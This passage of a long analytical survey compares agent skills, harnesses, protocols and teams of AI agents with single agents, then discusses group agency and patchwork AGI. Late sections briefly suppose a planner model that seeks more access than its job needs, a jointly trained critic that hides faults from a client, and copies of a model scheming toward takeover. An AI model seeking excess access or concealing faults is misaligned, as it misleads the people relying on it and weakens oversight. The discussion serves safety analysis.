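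The evidence about A2A is mostly examples. More than 150 organisations support it, and Huawei uses it to connect its phone assistant to agents inside apps. Li and colleagues counted about 2 million skills in public collections in spring 2026, up from 37,000 in January. They removed duplicates only within each collection, and nobody knows how many of these skills people use.

### How much skills help

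SkillsBench is a set of 87 tasks in eight fields, including finance, cybersecurity and natural science. Li and colleagues estimate that most would take a human specialist at least an hour. They ran 18 combinations of model and harness on every task, three times with relevant skills available and three times without. A script checked whether each attempt passed. The researchers required the skills to contain general expertise and rejected any that gave away the answer to a particular task.

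Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Li and colleagues also report the share of the remaining failures that skills eliminated:

normalised gain = (pass rate with skills − pass rate without) / (1 − pass rate without)

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, in the company's Codex harness, went from 46.8% to 66.5%. That is a gain of 19.7 percentage points out of a possible 53.2, or 37% of the possible improvement.

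Skills added 28.8 points on natural science tasks but only 11.6 on software engineering and 9.7 on mathematics, perhaps because models already learn more of the procedures for those two fields in training. Short and medium-length skills added about 20 points, while exhaustive ones added less than one. Skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, sometimes because they prescribed an elaborate method where the model's usual approach would have worked better.

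The average probably overstates what most users would gain. Li and colleagues excluded tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and every remaining task came with skills that suited it. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tested a less favourable situation, in which agents searched a collection of only general-purpose skills. Claude gained 3.0 points and used a skill in only 16% of its attempts. Two other models, Kimi and Qwen, did slightly worse than with no skills, apparently because they spent effort on irrelevant instructions. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) proposes to measure this difference across several models and harnesses, with and without memory from earlier work.

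### Skills written by people and by models

Li and colleagues also asked agents to write their own skills before attempting each task. All three agents tested scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than they did with no skills, whereas curated skills raised their scores by 18.2 to 24.8 points. Some of the self-written skills contained confidently stated errors, but the quality of the text explains only part of the drop. In other cases, the agent never opened the skill it had written, or writing it took effort away from the task.

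Models write much better skills when they can test and revise them. *SkillOpt* (2026) describes a method in which one model repeatedly rewrites a skill in response to another's results. A model that rewrote skills for its own use gained 56–74% as much as it did from skills rewritten by the stronger GPT-5.5. *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) cites another method, SkillAxe, which closes part of the gap between model-written and human-written skills by using feedback from agents' attempts. Models' first drafts are clearly worse than good human-written skills, but the size of the gap after revision is less clear.

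The strongest model doesn't always produce the best skills. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) reports 73.1% accuracy with skills based on several models' experience, compared with 36.0–59.4% for skills based on one model's. Among single models, weaker ones were better sources, possibly because their failures revealed more about what can go wrong. In *Work2Skill* (2026), by contrast, two models wrote skills from recordings of people using computers, and GPT-5.5's skills were better than those of the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B, whichever of the two models used them.

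### Whether weaker or stronger models gain more

Fifteen of the models in SkillsBench ran in the same harness, OpenHands. Grouping them by how well they did without skills gives this pattern:

| Pass rate without skills | Number of models | Average gain from skills (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Over 40% | 4 | 10.6 |
| 25% to 40% | 8 | 19.3 |
| Under 25% | 3 | 13.2 |

The models in the middle gained the most, though the groups are small. A plausible explanation is that a strong model already has much of the knowledge that a skill provides, while a weak one may be unable to follow it. *Skill Transfer* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that strong models fill in steps that a skill leaves out. Weak models skip these steps, so they gain little and sometimes do worse than without the skill. When Lan and colleagues rewrote skills to suit particular weak models, without changing the models,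 pass rates rose significantly. The rewritten skills helped strong models too.

Other results conflict with this pattern. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) found that smaller Claude, GPT and Gemini models benefited relatively more than larger ones. But part of its score measures how closely a model follows the skill, which favours any model given the skill. Kimi K2.6 also gained only 7.1 points in this study, far below its 20.6-point gain in SkillsBench. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) notes that several studies report larger relative gains for weaker models, but treats this as a hypothesis because the studies use different harnesses and define gains differently.

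A weaker model with skills can outperform a stronger model without them. MiniMax M2.7 passed 34.9% of tasks with skills, while GLM 5.1 passed slightly fewer, 32.7%, without them. When both had skills, GLM 5.1 passed 58.4%, and its lead over MiniMax was 23.5 percentage points, up from 14.6 when neither had them.

### Whether the parts are really interchangeable

A shared format guarantees that a part will connect, but not that it will work equally well everywhere. Li and colleagues tested three models both in their makers' own harnesses and in OpenHands:

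| Model | Harness | Without skills | With skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 60.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenHands | 33.8% | 52.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 43.0% | 61.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | OpenHands | 42.1% | 53.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 46.8% | 66.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenHands | 51.5% | 67.3% |

Gemini and Claude scored only 1 to 2 points lower in OpenHands than in their makers' own harnesses when they had no skills, but about 8 points lower when they did. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher in OpenHands, so a maker's own harness is not always the best one.

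ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments, shows a much larger effect. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models but 70.3% in the standard one. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes these results from ARC Prize, the test's organiser. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the standard setup (Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, 2026), so it did better than Astra under the same conditions. Astra's 100% is the highest score overall, but it can't be compared directly with Fable's 79% because the setups differed.

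The harness was replaceable in the sense that Astra could run in either setup, but changing it lowered Astra's score by nearly 30 points with the same model. An ability that appears only when a particular model runs in a particular harness is hard to attribute to either one, and a customer can't buy it by combining the best model with the best harness from another supplier.

Skills have similar limits. *SkillGen* (2026) reports 120 trials in which one model used a skill that another had produced. The skill added more than 5 points in 42% of trials but did harm in 30%. The rest include trials in which the method had already rejected the skill and switched it off, which counted as no difference. The most consistent success comes from *SkillCraft* (2026), in which skills written by Claude worked every time for all four models tested. However, the test covered only eight tasks, and the paper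 credits clearly defined inputs, which make a skill more like an ordinary tool.

*WikiSkill* (2026) traces some of the failures to workarounds for one model's quirks, which can mislead another model. Transfer between professional roles can fail too. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* compares versions of a skill for handling PDF files, each based on records of models working in one role. A version raised scores by 6.2 to 11.7 points in its own role, but lowered them by 4.8 to 7.5 points when agents used it in another.

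Sometimes the connection itself fails. An A2A program written for version 0.3 gets an error from an agent that supports only version 1.0, and a program that doesn't state its version counts as using 0.3. Ghumare explains that agents avoid this by supporting both versions. Programmers can fix these faults by reading the specification, but a skill that connects properly and makes the results worse is harder to notice.

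### Whether better models make these parts unnecessary

Many harness features and skills compensate for something a model does badly, and they become useless if later models do it well. This happened with the resets that Anthropic's engineers had added for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Someone who expects unified agents could therefore argue that today's components are temporary and that models will gradually be trained to do what the components do now.

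There is some evidence that more capable models benefit less from skills. In OpenHands, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 45.7% without skills and Opus 4.7 scored 42.1%. Adding skills raised Opus 4.8's score by 8.4 points and Opus 4.7's by 11.1. *SkillReducer* (2026) found that 10.7% of the skills it examined were never used, and suggests that capable models no longer needed them, although unclear descriptions could have the same effect.

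A skill that doesn't improve a model's results may be either unnecessary or ineffective. If the model passes 90% of tasks with or without the skill, it probably no longer needs the skill. If it passes only 10% either way, the skill has failed and needs improvement. *Beyond Gain* (2026) therefore recommends retiring a skill only when a model does well without it, and deciding this separately for each model. Removing skills from SkillsBench on this basis did not detectably reduce performance.

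Models can also absorb work that a protocol used to do. Until July 2026, an MCP server could track a series of requests as one session. The new version of the protocol has no sessions, so a shopping server, for example, gives the model an identifier for the basket, and the model has to include it in later requests. The maintainers made the change mainly so that any copy of a server could answer any request, but they also found that giving the model the identifier worked better than keeping the information where the model could not see it.

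But absorption is far from complete. GPT-5.5 had the best score without skills in SkillsBench, and skills still raised its score by 15.8 points in OpenHands. People also keep writing skills for new purposes, including procedures that don't appear in public training data. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) describes servers that supply skills along with tools. Some of these skills are tailored to a particular customer's account. Shopify uses a skill to help Claude redesign a merchant's online store, and can update it whenever Shopify's software changes, without waiting for Anthropic to train a new model.

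Other parts supply things that better training could not put into the weights. Agents would need these parts even if the unified forecast were right about where ability comes from, so continued use of them would be only weak evidence for the component forecast. The simplest example is live data. No model, however capable, can learn tomorrow's meetings from training that ended months ago, so it has to look them up in a calendar.

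Permissions are similar. A model may be able to delete a customer database, but the database's owner decides whether it is allowed to, and the server has to enforce that decision. Supabase, a database company, welcomed the July version of MCP because Supabase's tools can now prompt the user to confirm a deletion or the cost of a new project. These controls will probably matter more as models become more capable.

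A proof checker is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. It is useful because it is separate from the model that wrote the proof. A better model will make fewer mistakes and might write a better checker, but its confidence in its own proof is not an independent check. People may check routine work less often as errors become rare, but they would still have good reason to run the checker on a long proof that no human has read.

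## Teams of specialised agents compared with one agent

Once agents can pass each other tasks, several of them can work on one job. Some researchers expect general intelligence to appear in a team like this before any single model has it. Others think a team is mostly an expensive way to do what one good agent could do alone. Recent experiments seem to contradict each other, partly because researchers compared their teams with very different kinds of single agent.

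### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind define AGI as a general-purpose system that can do any task people routinely do. They hypothesise that a network of agents with complementary skills and tools may reach this level before any single agent does. The agents would send each task to whichever does it best, and break up tasks that none could manage alone. The researchers acknowledge Drexler's services as a precedent, but their main concern is safety. Most methods for testing and aligning AI assume a single system from a single developer, so people might not notice a general system that came together in a network.

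In one example, four agents can together produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income. Agent D, which can run code, uses the figures and the news to analyse trends. Agent A then writes the summary.

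Tomašev and colleagues also argue that a leading general model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough, which creates demand for many specialised agents. They add that even if the best models became much cheaper, specialists might still cost slightly less. If many specialists are used, progress would depend largely on routers and other systems that direct work to the right agent. The start-up Noeri is betting on many specialised models.

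The economic argument plausibly predicts what businesses will buy, but it gives the hypothesis little support. If a company chooses specialists because the general model costs too much, the general model could already do the work, so the ability didn't first appear in the network. Stronger support would have to come from tasks that a network can do but no single model can do at any price.

Tomašev and colleagues would call a group of agents a patchwork AGI if it routinely solved tasks that no member could solve alone, across enough subjects to count as general. To detect one forming, they would track the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete, how quickly new collaborations produce new abilities, and whether some agents develop stable, heavily used connections. A patchwork AGI might emerge with no clear moment of arrival, but a better orchestrator could also produce one suddenly.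 Human experts could fill some gaps in the agents' abilities, and the network would still qualify in a weaker sense if it set the objectives itself and gave people only narrow jobs.

It is hard to decide what an agent can do alone, because one that fails at a task in ten minutes might succeed in ten hours or on its fifth attempt. A fair test has to give the single agent the same tools as the team and about as much computation.

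### Limits that single models have outgrown

Part of the case for patchwork AGI rested on the limits of single models. Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models had a time horizon of less than three hours on software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The evaluator METR reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, so that premise is clearly out of date.

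Another premise was that each agent has access to only some tools, which is why the financial report needs agents B, C and D. But a general model in an ordinary harness can now search, read documents and run code by itself. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) gave single agents a terminal and let them write their own code to operate business software. These agents completed 73% to 79% of tasks, depending on the model. Agents limited to ready-made catalogues of tools completed 33% to 39%, mainly because the catalogues lacked operations that the tasks required.

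Tomašev and colleagues also mentioned limited context windows, which restrict how much text a model can take in at once. This still constrains any single agent, and is a better reason to expect teams to be useful.

### Where teams help and where they hurt

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a program joins their outputs without checking them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns the work and reviews the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debate with each other. A hybrid team combines an orchestrator with some direct discussion between agents. The researchers tested these arrangements with up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, 260 configurations in total. Every configuration used the same prompts and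 tools, and each team as a whole had a step limit comparable to the single agent's.

| Tasks | One agent | Best team | Relative change, best team | Relative change, worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | +1.7% | −19% |
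| Software repairs | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | −2.1% | −15% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | −39.1% | −70% |

The finance result is close to the patchwork example, and it doesn't depend on denying tools to the single agent. The single agent tended to follow one line of research and ran out of steps before covering the rest. In a centralised team, one agent could study the news, another the company's filings and a third its operations, and then the orchestrator combined their findings.

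In Minecraft, a single agent could make a stone wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent did anything useful, and the agents' messages to each other used up steps that the task needed.

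Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tend to lower performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. They consider this their most robust result, but it isn't an exact rule. On office tasks, a single agent scored 62.9% and decentralised teams still did slightly better. The strongest models in the study were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are well behind the best current ones. If the pattern still holds, better models will make teams unnecessary for many of these tasks, and people will use teams mainly for harder ones. This would follow from Shah's restated claim about structured systems.

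Teams were also less efficient. A single agent took an average of 7.2 turns, compared with 27.7 for a centralised team and 44.3 for a hybrid one. The centralised team had about a third as many successes per token, so its members would have to cost less than about a third as much per token for the team to be cheaper. (Kim and colleagues describe the token budgets as matched but also report that teams used up to 6.2 times as many tokens, so they probably matched only the limits on steps.)

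The reported error amplification factors, 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones, are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures caused. The corresponding factors for the share of tasks that failed were only about 1.1 to 1.3.

### Giving one agent the same budget

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that a single agent should usually win if it can do as much thinking as the team. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can see, and M the messages that pass between the members of a team. Since the agents write M from C, it can't contain any information about Y that C lacks:

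I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

I(Y; C) measures how much knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. Anyone who has C could write the same messages, M, and then do whatever the team does with them, so the best possible decision based on C is at least as good as the best one based on M. This result is called the data processing inequality.

The inequality is correct, but it matters less in practice than it seems to. It compares agents that use their information perfectly, while real models overlook things, especially in long texts. It also assumes that the single agent has all the information behind the team's messages, but a team whose members search different archives could collect more than one agent could take in.

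Tran and Kiela tested the argument on questions that require several linked facts. They used four models and capped the thinking tokens, which are the text a model writes while reasoning, before its answer. Teams had to divide the same allowance among their members. In the sequential team, a planner split each question into steps and agents worked through them in order. These are average scores across the four models and two sets of questions:

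| Thinking tokens allowed | One agent | Sequential team | Debating team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

Tran and Kiela discount the first row because 100 tokens are too few for useful reasoning. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent clearly outperformed the debating team. The team nearly caught up at 10,000 tokens, although the single agent used much less of its allowance.

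The two designs also made different mistakes. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent correctly answered 124 questions that the sequential team got wrong, and the team correctly answered 72 that the single agent got wrong. The team's advantage tended to come from considering more possibilities, and its errors from drifting away from the question. Choosing the right answer whenever either design produced it would have scored 39%, compared with 33% for the single agent, so a reliable way of checking answers would have affected the score more than the choice between designs.

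Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about teams in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026). They tested the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. The model scored 64.3% when it answered each question once. They then compared several methods that used up to about 20 times as much computing. Self-consistency, which takes a majority vote over repeated answers, scored 68.7%. Debate scored 70.0%, and mixture-of-agents, in which several copies propose answers and further copies combine them, scored 71.4%.

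At a comparable cost, debate therefore scored 1.3 points higher than voting, and mixture-of-agents scored 2.7 points higher than voting. Each score has a margin of error of about 3 points, so either difference could be due to chance, but Wunderlich and colleagues saw similar patterns on a second benchmark and with a smaller model. The gains from extra computing were larger on hard questions (9.0 points) than on easy ones (2.2 points).

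The broadest comparison so far, *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), finds that teams usually do worse than a single model. It re-analysed nine published studies with 516 team configurations. In 360 comparisons with a single model that could answer several times, usually with a vote among its answers, teams scored 5.1 percentage points lower on average. In 114 comparisons with a matched budget or limit, they scored 1.2 points lower. Across both groups, teams failed to beat the single model in 74% of comparisons.

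These averages don't show how often teams help in general. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits of teams, and one study supplied 180 of the 516 configurations. The nine also include all three of the studies above, so the synthesis is not independent of them. It uses Kim and colleagues' results only for software repairs and command-line tasks, which leaves out the large gain they found on finance tasks. Several of the studies are about debates between agents that all receive the same question, which differ greatly from teams of specialists with different documents and tools.

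### Why the results conflict

A large part of the disagreement comes from how much computing the single agent gets. In one of the studies that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-analysed, five agents each answered a question and then debated it. They scored 71.5% on average, compared with 67.0% for one agent that answered once. But a majority vote on the five opening answers scored 74.7%, and it used less computing because it needed no debate. More generally, of 123 team configurations that beat a single answer, 53 no longer did better when the single model could answer several times.

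Studies that try to give each method the same amount of computing can still disagree. In his own experiment on MMLU-Pro, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that mixture-of-agents scored 7.2 points below voting when both used the same number of tokens, whereas Wunderlich and colleagues had found that it scored 2.7 points above. He used a Llama model with 8 billion weights, while they used one with 70 billion and measured computing by estimated running time. Perhaps the smaller model was too weak to combine several answers well.

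Splitting up the work can help an agent that can't make good use of its context. When Tran and Kiela replaced 30% of the tokens in their agents' input with random ones, the single agent was still ahead, but at 70% the sequential team was clearly better. Few ordinary documents are that badly corrupted. When they instead added irrelevant sentences on the same topic, the single agent stayed ahead throughout.

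Context limits also constrain teams. An orchestrator with a 100,000-token context window can read at most 50 reports of 2,000 tokens each. A larger team needs intermediate agents to summarise the reports, and every summary can lose information. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, studied a simplified version of this problem, in which agents vote on a yes-or-no question and pass the results up through many layers. They proved that there is a sharp threshold above which each layer strengthens a weak tendency towards the right answer, and below which the tendency fades until the final vote is no better than chance. The threshold depends on how much information survives each message, how often the agents make the same mistakes, and how many votes each layer combines. So far they have tested the result only in simulations.

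Whether a task can be divided seems to matter more than how complex it is. Kim and colleagues gave financial analysis and Minecraft crafting almost the same complexity score, 0.41 and 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet teams did far better than a single agent on financial analysis and far worse on Minecraft. An analyst can study revenue without waiting for someone else to study costs, while each move in Minecraft depends on the result of the previous one.

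A team can also fail at a task that divides neatly if its agents share too little information. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five copies of a small model a choice between four candidates. All five saw evidence that favoured a wrong candidate, and each also had a few private clues that favoured the right one. After a debate, they chose correctly only 18% of the time, worse than guessing. A single copy with all the evidence was right 93% of the time. Copies that voted without talking were right only 1% of the time and used nearly as many tokens as the debaters, but every debater mentioned all of its private clues in only 6% of cases. Stronger models might share information more reliably.

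### Small agents against a large model

Cheap specialists would be more attractive if a team of small models could beat a much larger one. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), a paper from the machine learning conference ICLR, reports that teams of small Qwen models consistently outperformed substantially larger ones on GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants that require several steps and the use of tools. Each team had one orchestrator and a few specialised sub-agents. The teams did better even when the larger models had direct access to the tools.

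Wunderlich and colleagues found the opposite on exam questions. No arrangement of copies of the 8-billion-weight Llama reached 53% on MMLU-Pro, while the 70-billion-weight model scored 64.3% with a single answer. The largest arrangement even used more computing than the 70-billion-weight model. The results probably differ because GAIA tasks include searches and calculations that an orchestrator can hand out, whereas exam questions depend on knowledge, and another copy of a small model can't supply a chemistry fact that the model never learned.

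If a company can afford only one strong model in a team, it's unclear whether that model should be the orchestrator or a sub-agent. In the GAIA experiments, performance depended mainly on the orchestrator, and letting the sub-agents reason at length helped little or made results worse. Kim and colleagues found that strong sub-agents mattered more than a strong orchestrator in web research. Wunderlich and colleagues also got better results with strong workers. Their teams scored 69.6% when large models proposed answers for a small one to combine, and 52.9% when the roles were reversed. *Gaia2* (2026), which tests agents in environments that change while they work, gives some support to both views. Stronger sub-agents raised scores, but with Claude models as sub-agents, the team scored 29.3% under a Claude orchestrator and 16.2% under the weaker Llama 4 Maverick.

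Adding small models to a team can make it worse. In tests by Wunderlich and colleagues, a mixture-of-agents team with three large proposers scored 70.1%. A team with three large and two small proposers scored 67.5%, although it did more rounds of work.

### What each hand-off costs

Suppose a job has ten steps, each step succeeds 95% of the time, and a single failure ruins the result. If failures are independent, the chance that the whole job succeeds is:

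0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

If a checker catches four errors in five and the agents then correct them, the failure rate per step falls from 5% to 1%:

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

Ordinary review by other agents seems to catch far fewer errors. Kim and colleagues found that teams whose members checked each other's work reduced factual errors by an average of 22.7%. If the failure rate in this example fell by that much, the job would succeed about 67% of the time.

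The same arithmetic applies to a single agent, which also has ten steps to get through. A team has the added risk of losing something at each hand-off. If each step goes to a different agent and each of the nine hand-offs fails 2% of the time, the chance of success drops to about 50%:

0.95¹⁰ × 0.98⁹ ≈ 0.50

Specialists can make up for this by being better at their own steps. If they succeed at 98% of their steps, the team finishes the job about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for the single agent. At 96%, the team finishes only about 55% of the time. In this example, specialists need to succeed at about 96.7% of their steps for the team to match the single agent. Failures in real projects are rarely independent, and agents can sometimes recover from them, so these figures only illustrate how quickly small losses add up.

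### Proofs that a computer can check

Formal mathematics suits teams of agents best because a proof checker can test every part of the work. A team can divide a long proof into lemmas, smaller results that the main proof uses. The exact statement of a lemma serves as an interface, so other agents can rely on it without reading its proof. If an agent makes a mistake, the checker rejects its work, so the team loses some time but does not build on a false result.

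Two projects in 2026 showed that teams of agents can produce computer-checked proofs of major theorems within weeks. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that dozens of agents under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long. Dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, completed the computer-checked version in 24 days and exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

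Teams have an obvious advantage in speed, which comparisons that count only tokens leave out. If 36 agents worked without pause for 11 days, one agent at the same pace would need more than a year to do the same work. A company might pay much more in total to get the result that soon.

Neither project shows that a team is better than one agent using the same total amount of computation. Both started from proofs that mathematicians had already found and divided into smaller results, so the agents did not have to work out the whole division themselves. A checker can't verify that a formal statement means what people intended, so a person still has to read the definitions and the final theorem.

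Most work is harder to check. In the financial report, a program can confirm that the revenue figures match the filings, but not that agent D chose the right trends to analyse. Software is in between, because tests catch many faults but miss those that nobody thought to test for.

### Whether copies of one model count as specialists

Many of these teams consist of copies of one model with different instructions. The copies can do different work, but they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose N agents each estimate a number, v is the average squared error of one estimate, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' errors. Under the assumptions that Liu and colleagues use, and ignoring anything lost in communication, the average of all N estimates has a squared error of:

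v(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

If the errors are independent, ρ is 0, and five agents reduce the squared error to 0.2v. If ρ is 0.5, five agents reduce it only to 0.6v, and a thousand reduce it to about 0.5v. Extra copies eventually add almost nothing because they all share the remaining errors.

Debate can make copies of one model more likely to agree on a wrong answer. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi had five copies of a model debate MMLU-Pro questions, they agreed unanimously on a wrong answer to 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers.

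Combining different models has not reliably avoided this problem so far. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on web research. Centralised mixtures scored an average of 12.6 points lower than teams using only the stronger model, while decentralised mixtures scored 2.0 points higher. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined a Llama model with a Qwen model and found that their errors were less alike, but voting improved by only 0.3 points. These mixtures used general models of different sizes and makes, and none included models deeply trained for different professions.

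Copies of the same model can still specialise through the documents, tools and skills that people give them. A copy with a hospital's records can answer questions that an otherwise identical copy can't. But each copy could do the other's job if they swapped these materials.

That makes copies useful specialists for a business, but poor evidence for patchwork AGI. The hypothesis requires agents with complementary abilities, and a copy that could take over any other copy's job is already a generalist. The 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem are harder to classify. A single copy given 10,000 times as long might have found the same proof, or it might have spent years on a bad idea when other copies would have tried something else.

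## When a system of many parts acts as one agent

Whether a system of many parts acts as one agent depends on what the parts do together. We can't tell from its construction alone, because a system built from exchangeable parts can still have a single goal.

### What makes a group an agent

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit give an influential account of agency that doesn't require a single brain. They hold that an agent represents how things are, has motivations about how things should be, and can use both to bring the world closer to its motivations. It must also be at least minimally rational, so its representations should respond to evidence and be reasonably consistent.

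Staying consistent is harder for a group than it looks. Suppose three AI agents advise a drug company by majority vote. All three accept that the company should run a trial if and only if the drug is both safe and promising.

| | Safe? | Promising? | Run the trial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

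Each agent is consistent, but the group accepts both conditions and rejects what follows from them. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. The group could avoid it by voting only on the two conditions and deriving the decision from the results, but it would then recommend the trial even though two of its three members oppose it. An orchestrator that collects findings from several agents and draws its own conclusion can also reach one that most of those agents reject.

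A company usually meets List and Pettit's conditions. Its accounts and reports represent its situation, its board adopts targets, and its managers change course when results fall short. The company can keep pursuing the same target even after all its staff have been replaced. A market arguably represents things too, because its prices reflect what thousands of traders know. But buyers want low prices and sellers want high ones, and the market as a whole does not adjust its behaviour to reach any outcome.

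A fleet of AI agents could act as one agent or as many separate ones. Suppose a retailer runs 1,000 copies of one model. If each copy answers a different customer and keeps no record, the fleet as a whole has no target. But suppose all the copies write to one sales record, and an orchestrator compares it with a monthly target and reassigns copies when sales fall behind. That fleet meets the conditions for acting as one agent, even though the retailer could replace any copy. One way to tell the two fleets apart is to block a route to the goal. If the retailer shut down its email channel, the second fleet would try to make up the lost sales elsewhere, while the first would answer fewer customers.

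By this standard, a team can be an agent for one afternoon and then disband. Being an agent is not dangerous in itself, and most companies are supposed to be agents. The danger depends more on what the goal is, how long it lasts and whether people can change it.

### Dividing agency into four parts

One proposal, inspired by Drexler's work, splits agency into goals, awareness of the situation, planning and the ability to act. A person who wants tea has a goal, knows where the kettle is, plans to go downstairs to it and has hands to fill it. People often get some of these parts from others. A client describes their circumstances to a career coach, who supplies a plan. A doctor who runs tests and prescribes home treatment supplies awareness as well as a plan. A doctor who treats a patient in a coma supplies everything except the goal, which comes from the patient's wishes.

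Developers could build AI systems along these lines, with a written goal, a model that plans, databases that describe the situation and tools that act. The planner would have no aims of its own, and the written goal could do nothing by itself, but the four connected parts can together meet List and Pettit's conditions for agency. Keeping the parts separate still gives people a way to control the system, because they can read the goal, rewrite it or take away the tools.

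That advantage depends on the parts staying separate in use. Planning for a goal without adopting it seems clearly possible, since a homeowner can work out how a burglar would get in without wanting to steal anything. But a planner needs a lot of information about the situation, and passing that information to it takes time and loses detail. Developers therefore have a reason to put awareness and planning in one model, and general models already combine them.

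Goals are harder to keep out of the planner. An instruction to increase sales doesn't specify whether the system may mislead customers. The planner has to settle such questions itself, so its own dispositions become part of the system's goals in practice. Training a planner on the results of its plans could also give it aims that distort its advice, as a conflict of interest can distort a person's.

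Developers could look for such aims by giving the planner opposite goals, such as expanding a data centre and closing the same one. If both plans give the planner more access than either job needs, it is probably adding an aim of its own. Developers would still need to judge what the plans have in common, because a planner that avoids breaking the law would do so in both, and this would be much less worrying.

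The ability to act can probably be separated most cleanly from the model. A server can reject a model's request regardless of the model's aim, but editing a written goal cannot remove a disposition from the model's weights.

### Why separate parts might come to act as one

The argument that a composed system will cohere, or come to act as a single agent, goes roughly as follows:

1. Copies of one model share the same dispositions.
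2. Training agents on their joint result rewards them for coordinating.
3. Owners want one accountable decision-maker.
4. So systems of many agents will tend to pursue one set of goals.

*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (Barnett, 2023) credited Drexler with predicting millions of AIs rather than one huge system that acts as a unified entity. A commenter objected that the copies of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, were identical, with the same memories, the same upgrades and, apart from whatever the prompts added, the same values. The commenter thought that even if ChatGPT were scheming to take over the world, it would have less internal conflict than a human being.

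Barnett agreed that the copies were a significant point against Drexler's view, but denied that they acted as one agent. He argued that GPT-4 did not coordinate with other instances of itself to achieve long-term goals, and that its values could change with the prompt. He thought it was speculative to say that the copies had no factions, because nobody had yet watched groups of them work together. The commenter replied that future systems would have more of their goals in their weights, partly because companies were trying to put them there.

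Copies with identical dispositions can still have opposite goals, as when the two law firms use one general model on opposite sides of a case. Copies share a goal only if their dispositions favour the same outcome in the world, such as a particular company's success, whichever copy is acting and whoever is instructing it. So the premise about dispositions is true, but it supports the conclusion much less than it seems to unless training also instils a goal of that kind.

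The effect of joint training depends on what developers reward. Suppose they train a writer and a critic together and reward both whenever a client approves a report. The critic gains nothing by mentioning a fault that the client would have missed, so training pushes it to stay silent. Rewarding the critic for each genuine fault it finds would encourage it to report such faults. Agents rewarded for a joint result will probably coordinate better to achieve it, but they won't necessarily develop a goal that outlasts the task.

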